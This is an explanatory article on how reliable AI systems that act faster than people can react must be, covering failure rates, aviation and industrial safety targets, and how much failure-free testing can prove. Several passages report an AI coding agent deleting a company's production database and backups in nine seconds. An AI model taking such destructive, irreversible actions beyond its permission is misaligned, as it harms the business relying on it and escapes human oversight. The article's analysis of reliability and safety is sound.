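# How reliable AI must be when it decides faster than people can react, and how far testing can show it

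## What reliability means for machine-speed decisions

Reliability is the ability of a system to do its job without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers have long measured it in aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and they now have to measure it in AI systems. With some of these, a person reads the output before anything happens. Others act alone and fast, screening card payments, trading shares, steering vehicles, defending computer networks or carrying out tasks inside a company's software. Their mistakes can do damage before anyone sees them. The people who run such a system therefore depend on how rarely it errs and on how accurately they know its error rate before they switch it on.

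In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to allow or block each payment as it arrives. The system makes 100 decisions a second, or 8.64 million a day, and each takes effect immediately. If 99.99% of its decisions are right, it makes 864 mistakes a day, compared with about nine if 99.9999% are right.

### Machine speed

A decision happens at machine speed when it takes effect in less time than a person needs, after the first sign of trouble, to understand the problem and act. Someone monitoring the system cannot stop that decision, though they may be able to stop later ones. In the bank's case, if a clerk needs one second to react, another 100 decisions go through in that time.

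Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, say that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities the quickest a person can notice something and physically react is about a second. They searched stock price records from 2006 to 2011 for jumps and crashes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, in which a price ticked at least ten times in one direction without a reversal and moved by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520, including a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds, too short for any trader to respond. They argued that below about a second only machines set prices, and that trading programs crowd into the same strategies. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, cast doubt on the crowding explanation. In at least 60%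 of the events they studied, a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change, so feedback between algorithms need not be the cause.

People who are busy with something else take longer to react. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself, and the driver may watch a video until the car reaches its limits and signals the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases in their review found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail on the slow side, so a fair number of drivers need much longer than the average.

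In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car signaled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. That is roughly a fifth of the time the average driver needs. The driver is nominally the fallback in these cars, but by this comparison the lane departure happens faster than the average driver can react.

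Whether an AI acts at machine speed depends on the whole arrangement it operates in, not just on the model or the time elapsed. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of the software company PocketOS said that an AI coding agent (a language model that can run tools and call outside services) deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Nine seconds is long enough for an attentive person to object. But nobody had the chance, because a single call to the cloud provider did the deleting and, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the provider's system had no confirmation step at that point. If the same agent had had to wait for a person to approve the deletion, it would not have been acting at machine speed.

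### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy on a test set is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of examples, while reliability concerns how a system performs in use. The US standards institute NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this definition by requiring any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. An average benchmark score provides some of the evidence, but it doesn't define failure or describe the operating conditions.

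A failure here is a decision or action that is wrong in a way that matters for the stated purpose. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. A system that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time, but it misses all 864 frauds a day. A screener with the same accuracy might catch most of the frauds and wrongly block several hundred honest customers instead. The bank would not regard the two as equivalent, so it has to decide first which mistakes matter and whether to count each kind separately.

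Two systems with the same success rate can also differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a consistency score. They run each task five times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five also succeeds 80% of the time, but its consistency is 0.36, and its users cannot tell which run will fail.

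Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The evidence is thin in places, since the customer-service set has only 26 tasks, each benchmark ran with a single software setup, and different metrics could change the overall scores. The results still support the narrower claim that accuracy can improve much more than consistency. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts alone.

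Reliability concerns how often a system fails, while safety concerns how bad the failures are. A failure count would record the PocketOS deletion as a single failure, regardless of the damage. By Techzine's account, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the data, the latest restore point was months old, and staff had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere cannot offset any worsening in it. Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness as an average, since it is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that does minor harm, with a weight of 0.25, in 4% of them.

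### Failure rates, nines and the mix of inputs

A failure rate needs a unit, such as per decision, per hour or per mile, because the same number means very different things in each. Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the two basic definitions of reliability. Over *n* runs with *f* failures, reliability is 1 − *f*/*n*. Over time, it is the probability that no failure has occurred by time *t*. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many runs the system completes in a given time.

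A failure rate of "one in a million" depends on the unit. Per hour, it is one failure in about 114 years, according to *Software Process & Product Quality*, a set of course slides from RIT. Per decision, at the bank's 100 decisions a second, it is one failure in under three hours. Specialists also make mistakes when converting between units. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) converts one death per billion miles at 25 miles an hour into 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A billion miles at that speed takes 40 million hours, so the rate should be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, sixteen times lower.

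Engineers often express the share of correct decisions in nines. Three nines means 99.9%, and six nines means 99.9999%. For the invented payment system, these levels give the following results.

| Nines | Share right | Failures per hour | Failures per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.9% | 360 | 8,640 | 10 seconds |
| Four | 99.99% | 36 | 864 | 100 seconds |
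| Five | 99.999% | 3.6 | 86 | 17 minutes |
| Six | 99.9999% | 0.36 | 8.6 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Eight | 99.999999% | 0.0036 | 0.09 | 11.6 days |

If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At six nines, the bank would have a failure-free day about once in fifteen years. It would need eight nines for most days (about 92%) to be failure-free. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Pan and colleagues point out that failure counts in field records can vary more than simple models allow. This can happen when the system misreads one kind of payment and a shop sends a thousand of that kind in an afternoon, so the failures come together.

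This is also why a failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the system. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose that the payment system fails once in a million on ordinary payments and once in a thousand on first-time transfers abroad. If such transfers make up 0.1% of the traffic, the bank sees about 17 failures a day. If a holiday season raises their share to 1%, the bank sees about 95 a day, even though the model hasn't changed. To estimate the failure rate in real use, testers have to draw test cases in the same proportions as real use, or at least correct for the difference.

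The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system's makers declare it fit for use. In driving it is called the operational design domain, and it might cover motorways in dry weather. The domain defines which inputs are allowed, while the profile describes how often each arrives. However good a system's record, it doesn't support a claim of reliability on inputs outside the domain. The cars in the review by Liang and colleagues ask the driver to take over when they reach the limit of their domain. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability stays valid only while conditions stay materially the same, and that a new model, tool or prompt also counts as a change of conditions.

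### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

Testing means running the system and observing what it does. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two kinds of testing in the US Air Force. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions, and a system that passed developmental testing can still fail this.

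Bloomfield and Rushby start from requirements, which state what a system should bring about in the world. They derive specifications from these to define how the system should behave, then derive the implementation from the specifications. Validation checks whether the requirements are right, meaning that a system that met them would be safe and useful in its actual surroundings. Verification checks whether the specifications are faithful to the requirements and the implementation to the specifications.

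Verification can be split into three tasks: checking that the specification matches the requirements, that the code matches the specification, and that any code nobody required does no harm. Such unrequired code is common. For example, a program may need only sines and cosines, but installing it brings in a whole mathematical library.

The bank's requirement might be to stop payments that the account holder did not authorise. Its specification might be to block any transfer above a certain sum to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. Even if programmers correctly verify that the code meets this specification, thieves can still steal smaller sums, so the specification has not been properly validated against the requirement.

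Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers set out the grounds for it in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Testing provides some of that evidence, but in the strictest applications it cannot provide all of it, because that would require far too many tests. For conventional software, the rest comes from understanding how the system works.

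### Learned and written behaviour

Engineers lack that understanding of a learned system. In conventional software, people decide what the program should do and write instructions that do it. In machine learning, developers collect examples and use a training procedure to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on the examples are good enough. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights. Bloomfield and Rushby write that traditional assurance needs reasons why a system behaves safely, which engineers can state and check, whereas developers of a learned system hope that good behaviour on the training examples will carry over to similar cases.

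There is often no complete specification to check an AI system against. For example, to verify the system a self-driving car uses to recognise what is on the road in the traditional way, Bloomfield and Rushby would want to know what it should represent, how accurate it must be and which inaccuracies can lead to harm. They would then want to see a specification and an implementation that meets it. Typically none of this exists. Training examples are used in place of the specification, and they are always incomplete. The National Academies committee is certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

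There is also no readable reason for each output a neural network produces. If a written rule blocks a payment, a programmer can find the rule, but if a neural network blocks it, the immediate explanation is a very long sum over the weights. Language models do print steps that look like reasons, but Pan and colleagues warn that these steps may not match the process that produced the conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2024 that researchers could link some concepts learned by these models to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but judged this progress still well short of what assurance requires.

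The contrast between written software and learned systems can be overstated. Written software can have faults even when its rules are readable. The expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from explicit rules, often went wrong because individually sensible rules could contradict one another or leave gaps when combined. A learned system can also have a partial specification. The bank can state exactly that no payment may leave a closed account, and programmers can verify ordinary code that enforces this rule. But the bank cannot write a complete rule for which payments look like fraud, which is largely why it needs a learned model for that task.

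## How a reliability target is set

A reliability target is the highest failure rate that the people responsible for a system will accept. They decide which failures matter, how much harm each one does, and how much of that harm they can tolerate in a given period, such as a year or an hour. Then they divide the number of failures they can tolerate in that period by the number of decisions the system makes in it. A system running at machine speed makes so many decisions that a limit that sounds modest, such as one serious mistake a year, requires a very small failure rate per decision.

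### From tolerable harm to a rate per decision

Suppose the bank in the earlier example can afford to lose £1 million a year to each kind of mistake its payment system makes. The worst kind, releasing a large fraudulent transfer that nobody can get back, costs £1 million, so the bank can tolerate one a year. At 100 decisions a second, the system makes about 3.15 billion decisions a year. The permitted error rate is therefore about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, a stricter target than nine nines.

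Refusing an honest customer's card in a shop is a much milder mistake. The customer confirms the payment on her phone and tries again, and the bank loses perhaps £5 in staff time and goodwill. The same £1 million covers 200,000 of these errors a year, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ per decision, which is slightly better than four nines (99.99%) reliability. The two targets differ by a factor of 200,000, although they apply to the same system.

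Both figures are averages. If serious errors are independent and average one a year, a given year has a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A bank that wants more certainty can instead choose *P*, the tolerable chance of any serious error within a time *t*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study of programs such as flight controls, give the conversion. If a system makes *K* decisions per unit of time and each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. For small *p* this is very nearly 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ. Setting it equal to *P* and solving for *p* gives:

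*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*K t*)

When *P* is small, −ln(1 − *P*) is almost the same as *P*, so the formula roughly divides the tolerable chance by the number of decisions. If the bank accepts a 1% chance of a serious error in a year, it needs an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻¹² per decision, about a hundredth of the rate that would average one error a year.

Butler and Finelli apply the formula to a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour flight. The computer handles 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 in a flight, so *p* must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one wrong output in 360 trillion. They estimate that testing to confirm this would take over a million years. A slower system has an easier target. If it handles one input a minute and its limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, *p* can be as high as 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹.

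The formula counts any wrong output as a failure of the whole system. This suits payments, where each decision is separate. It can be too strict for a flight computer, which may correct a bad output a tenth of a second later, before the aircraft has moved noticeably.

### Aviation

The best-known target of this kind is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets it out in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe enough. The guidance permits a lower probability for failures with worse effects.

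| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| No safety effect | No requirement |
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together. Checking the total for every hazard at once was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions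 and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Although the figure rests partly on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption, the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

Bloomfield and Rushby derive the same figure from how much an aircraft type flies. Regulators want no catastrophic failure of a given kind during the type's operating life. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA, the European regulator, also uses 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures in one category of vertical take-off aircraft, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

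The FAA warns that 10⁻⁹ is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not sufficient evidence of safety if experience shows that the failure can happen. Its rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability. The same principle applied to AI would rule out a design in which one wrong output from one model could bring down an aircraft.

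The FAA also restricts how manufacturers average the risk. If a failure matters only during one phase of flight, such as landing, they have to assess the risk in that phase and may not spread it over the hours of cruising. The bank could make the same mistake by averaging over all its payments, because millions of easy card purchases would hide a poor failure rate on large transfers.

### Industrial safety systems

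The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the limits for equipment that has to act only occasionally. At level 1, the equipment may fail between once in every 10 and once in every 100 times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 permits between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

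Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how engineers turn a tolerable risk into a safety integrity level. They divide the tolerable rate of the harmful event by the rate at which the safety system has to act. If the pressure in a pipe becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the safety system may fail once in every 2,000 times it has to act, which puts it in level 3. By the same division, a good safety system lets engineers set a looser target for the controller that regulates the pressure, as long as the two do not fail for the same reason.

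For systems in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets limits per hour instead. According to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, more than one demand a year counts as frequent, and a payment system would far exceed that. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on software safety, gives the range for level 1 hardware as one failure in 100,000 to one million hours.

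A target can look much stricter in one unit than in another. The bank's target of one serious error a year is one in 8,760 hours, more than ten times too frequent even for level 1. The bank would therefore be wrong to advertise its system as "beyond SIL 4", even though the same target expressed per decision, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, is about 30,000 times smaller than the strictest limit per demand.

The standard doesn't specify which level a particular application needs, as Omron notes. It defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable "based on the current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this leaves open who does the accepting. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads when he wrote, and people went on driving. If that counts as acceptance, German roads are safe by definition, and so are every other country's.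 His objection applies to any target derived from tolerable harm, because the target is easy to calculate only after someone has chosen how much harm is tolerable.

The standard also defines harm narrowly, as only injury or damage to health. Ladkin's example is an airliner that ran off the runway at Quito in 2007 and had to be scrapped. Nobody was hurt, so under IEC 61508 no hazardous event took place. The AI agent's deletion of the PocketOS database wouldn't count either, although the company would surely want a reliability target that covered it.

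A target can also be stricter than the lowest failure rate anyone is allowed to claim. The book chapter reports that the British nuclear industry has a claim limit of 10⁻⁵ per operating hour for common-cause faults, which make several components fail together. An engineer who calculates a lower failure rate still has to use 10⁻⁵.

### Human drivers

For self-driving cars, the obvious comparison is a human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. They doubt that the public would accept a roughly tenfold improvement, to one death per billion miles (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 miles an hour), though it might seem a reasonable target. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that a tenfold improvement was "nowhere near good enough", because even 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars would be a disaster.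 They say it is widely accepted that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At the same speed, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a range that includes the aviation figure.

One car executive's opinion is weak evidence that a view is "widely accepted". Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the robotaxi company Cruise, which lost its licence in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit, though they add that Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed. The case suggests that people judge a machine's accidents more harshly than their own. But Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year when Diess spoke, so the outcome he called a disaster would have saved nearly 2,900 lives a year. The factors of 100 and 1,000 are predictions about what the public will tolerate, and a regulator who waits for systems to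 meet them accepts the deaths from human driving in the meantime.

The human error rate per decision depends heavily on which errors are counted. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an online post, starts from one US road death per 100 million miles and assumes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. A reply to another post, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, puts the crash rate at very roughly one per 100,000 miles, or one error in 10 million decisions on the same assumption. Most driving errors don't cause a crash, so the rate of all driving errors must be higher still. Anyone who says an AI must match a human driver's reliability should specify which of these rates they mean.

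### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may need many steps to finish one task, and a single bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, the agent can fail on only about one step in 10,000. The conversion formula gives the same result when the number of steps replaces *K t*.

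The 37% figure is often too low. An agent that checks its work and repairs nine out of ten bad steps performs like one with 99.9% success per step. Failures may also bunch together. If all the bad steps fall in the same 1% of tasks, the other 99% of tasks succeed, even though the average step is no more reliable than before. But repair works only when the damage can be undone, and an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it. For actions like that, the designer should use the result of the multiplication without adjusting it.

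Failures also add up across the parts of a system. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* instructs engineers to add the hourly failure rates of all the parts in a safety chain and compare the total with the limit for the level. The 61508 Association similarly adds the probabilities of failure per demand for a system that protects against high pressure. The sensors contribute 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the control electronics about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the valves 1.05 × 10⁻³, for a total of one failure in 777 demands. The valves account for about four-fifths of this, so better electronics would barely help. The total rises to one in 295 when the calculation allows for inspections that miss some faults and for more failures with a shared cause.

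The same reasoning applies to a payment system made up of a model, a customer database and a network. If the allowed failure rate for the whole system is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, the model gets only part of that allowance.

### Rare events and false alarms

A detector needs one target for missed events and another for false alarms. When the event is rare, meaning its base rate is low, false alarms usually far outnumber real detections.

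Of the bank's 8.64 million payments a day, 864 are fraudulent. Suppose the system catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of honest payments. It would then block about 855 frauds and 8,639 honest payments a day. The system would be right about 99.9% of all payments, yet 91% of the payments it blocked would be honest.

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real events caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For half of the alarms to be real, *f* has to be about as small as *b*, so the bank could block no more than about one honest payment in 10,000. For an event that occurs once in a million payments, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce roughly a thousand false alarms for each real one.

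If each false alarm costs the bank £5, its 8,639 wrongly blocked payments a day cost nearly £16 million a year, far above the £1 million it allowed. Meeting its target false-alarm rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ would cut them to about 550 a day. The bank could reach that number by blocking fewer payments, but it would then miss more frauds, so it has to set the targets for false alarms and missed frauds together.

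### Does AI need to be nearly perfect?

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI should meet a stricter standard than any earlier technology because society will depend on it more. Dependence is hard to reverse, and the post compares it to Ireland's reliance on the potato before the blight. AI systems also increasingly use one another's output, so a mistake in one can spread to many others. A widely used system will eventually encounter every kind of situation, so a safety technique that works in most situations will at some point fail.

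Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that search engines are very unreliable and still useful. Another asked which properties actually need many nines of reliability. A third described the core catcher, a floor beneath a nuclear reactor shaped to spread out molten fuel after all other defences have failed. Its designers assume that the worst will happen and provide something simple that still works when it does. *Five Nine Problems*, a blog post by a software engineer, takes a middle position. A product that is right 90% or 99% of the time can be excellent if people value its successes and can live with its failures, but some problems can't be solved with that level of reliability.

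Aviation practice supports the critics. The FAA sets no probability requirement for passenger entertainment systems, and it allows minor failures to be a million times as likely as catastrophic ones. If an industry as safety-conscious as aviation doesn't demand near-perfection from every part of an aircraft, it is hard to see why a bank should demand it from every card payment.

The case for looser targets assumes that mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but whether that's true depends on more than the model. PocketOS could have restored its database quickly if it had kept recent backups on a separate volume. Minor mistakes can also do serious harm when many happen at once. If many banks use the same model and it starts to refuse every payment to a certain supermarket chain, each refusal does little harm, but together they stop people across the country from buying food. A target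 per decision doesn't capture this risk, and the concern about dependence in the post seems right here.

"Near-100%" is therefore a poor target for both minor and serious errors. For a card refused in a shop, 99.99% is nearly good enough. For transfers that nobody can recover, even 99.9999% falls well short, because at the bank's volume that would still mean more than 3,000 serious errors a year.

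### Targets for AI agents

As of October 2026, no regulator, military body or AI developer is publicly known to have set a numerical failure-rate target for AI agents in general. Companies may well have set targets internally or in contracts. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't give a figure.

British defence guidance takes a similar approach. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tells project teams to set thresholds according to the use and the consequences of failure, with a higher standard in combat than in training. An AI system that replaces people or an older system has to be at least as reliable as what it replaces. The card sets no numerical threshold, and it is a discussion aid rather than binding policy.

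The comparison with people is sensible, but hard to apply to agents. Governments have counted road deaths for decades, but nobody keeps a national record of how often engineers delete a live database by mistake. Agents also act faster than people. An agent that errs as rarely per action as an engineer, but takes a hundred times as many actions a day, will cause a hundred times as many failures. Its owners might reasonably require it to match the engineer's failure rate per day instead, which would make the target per action a hundred times stricter.

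## How much failure-free testing is needed

The simplest way to check a failure rate is to run the system on many cases and count its failures. If there are none, this zero-failure test can rule out, with some confidence, a failure rate above a certain limit, though it can't prove that the system never fails. The more cases the system gets right, the lower that limit. One person can check enough cases for a three-nines target in under two weeks. Checking enough for the bank's target on serious errors would take nearly 90,000 people a full year.

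### The zero-failure bound

A system with failure rate *p* per decision gets *n* independent decisions right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the *n* at which this chance drops to 5%, so that a system with failure rate *p* would pass only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, if the target allows one failure in a certain period, the system must run for three such periods without a failure. The bank's target allows one serious error a year (3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision), so it needs three years' worth of payments, or about 9.5 billion, without a serious error.

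If one failure turns up, the testers can still make the same claim with a longer test. They now need the *n* at which a system with failure rate *p* would show at most one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 4.7/*p*

For the bank, that is about 15 billion payments. The testers should choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan for 3/*p* cases and extend the test to 4.7/*p* only when they see a failure, a system exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

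All this applies to a system that stays the same. Repairing the fault that caused the failure creates a new version. According to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the developers must then restart the test unless they can show that the change doesn't invalidate the earlier results. This is hard to show for a learned model, because retraining can alter its answers to any input.

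### What 95% confidence means

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) define 95% confidence to mean that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This describes the test, so it does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. That is an easy mistake, and even specialists make it. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its condition.

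The difference can be large. Suppose suppliers offer the bank 1,000 fraud models. Ten of them practically never make a serious error, and the other 990 make serious errors slightly more often than the target allows. All 10 good models pass the test, and so do about 50 of the others. So about five in six of the models that pass are not good enough, even though each passed at 95% confidence.

A good system can also fail the test. A model that errs half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* cases without a failure. If it errs a tenth as often as allowed, the chance is 74%. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore need a system with an error rate well below the target.

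### Running the tests and judging the answers

A thousand copies of the bank's model, each handling 100 payments a second, could run 9.5 billion payments in about 26 hours. Most of the work is checking whether the answers are right. If a person needs one minute to judge each case and works 1,800 hours a year, the checking takes the following time.

| Highest failure rate per decision | Cases without a failure (95% confidence) | Checking time |
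|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (three nines) | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ (four nines) | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (the bank's target for refused cards) | 47,000 | 790 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ (six nines) | 3 million | 28 person-years |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the bank's target for serious errors) | 9.5 billion | 87,500 person-years |

The checkers would also have to be more accurate than the model. Ladkin and Littlewood say the method requires testers to detect every failure and report no false ones. A checker who misjudged one payment in a thousand would report 9.5 million failures that never happened.

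The bank can reduce the work if it knows in advance which payments can cause a serious error. Suppose only one payment in 10,000 is a transfer large enough to lose £1 million. The bank can then test only large transfers. It needs 945,000 of them, which take about nine person-years to check. But these must still be three years' worth of real large transfers, or cases just as varied.

It could also wait for customers to report fraud, which works up to a point for payments that the system allowed. But if the system blocked a payment, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem in a car with a safety monitor, a program that can let a planned manoeuvre go ahead or brake instead. If the monitor lets the manoeuvre go ahead, the car's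 records show whether that was safe. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what the car and the other road users would have done, so the answer depends on the simulation.

Salako and Muhammad also warn about records that note a failure but not its kind, so an analyst can't tell a missed danger from a false alarm. They show that trying to get round this by assuming the worst can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

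People don't have to judge the answers if a program, known as a test oracle, can do it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, tested a control algorithm that was already in service, using an executable version of its specification as the oracle. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second with the oracle and around a million without it, so judging the answers took nearly all the time. At 320 tests a second per core, 32 cores would get through the bank's 9.5 billion cases in 11 days, but the bank has no executable specification of fraud to use as an oracle.

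### Flight software

Researchers calculated similar test times for conventional software decades ago. If Butler and Finelli's flight computer only just meets its target, a single copy runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of such expensive systems. These are the expected times to a single failure, and a zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes three times as long.

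The faster a system handles inputs, the longer it takes to test. If a test of one input takes *R* seconds, the system handles *K* inputs per unit of time, and it is allowed to fail with probability *P* in a mission of length *t*, the expected test time is about *RKt*/*P*. Butler and Finelli calculated this for a 10-hour mission with *P* = 10⁻⁹ and a tenth of a second per test.

| Decision rate | Expected test time |
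|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A few days of testing can cover centuries of decisions for a system that decides once a month, but testing saves no time for a system that decides ten times a second. Butler and Finelli consider even the estimated test times for slower systems optimistic, because these systems usually take longer to process each input and someone still has to judge the answers.

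Reliability growth models seem to make a long test of a program's latest version unnecessary. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, and the failure rate drops with each repair. A growth model fits a curve to these drops and extends it to predict the latest version's failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six repairs. On the fitted curve, it would reach the flight computer's target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs.

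Programmers have to find a fault before they can repair it. The last fault to be repaired shows up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten tests a second would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered a much easier case, a system with one input a minute that testers can run a thousand times faster than real time, but finding the last fault would still take 19 to 66 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to failure rates above one in ten thousand holds at one in a hundred trillion, which nobody has checked.

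In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined every kind of evidence that engineers offered for very high reliability: reliability growth models, long tests of an unchanged system, calculations for designs with backup components, and good engineering practice. Each supports claims up to some limit. Combining them raises the limit, but in some applications it remains several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such requirements for systems that rely on complex software. Society could do without these systems, use them with limited confidence, or accept a looser target and admit that this is a political decision about risk.

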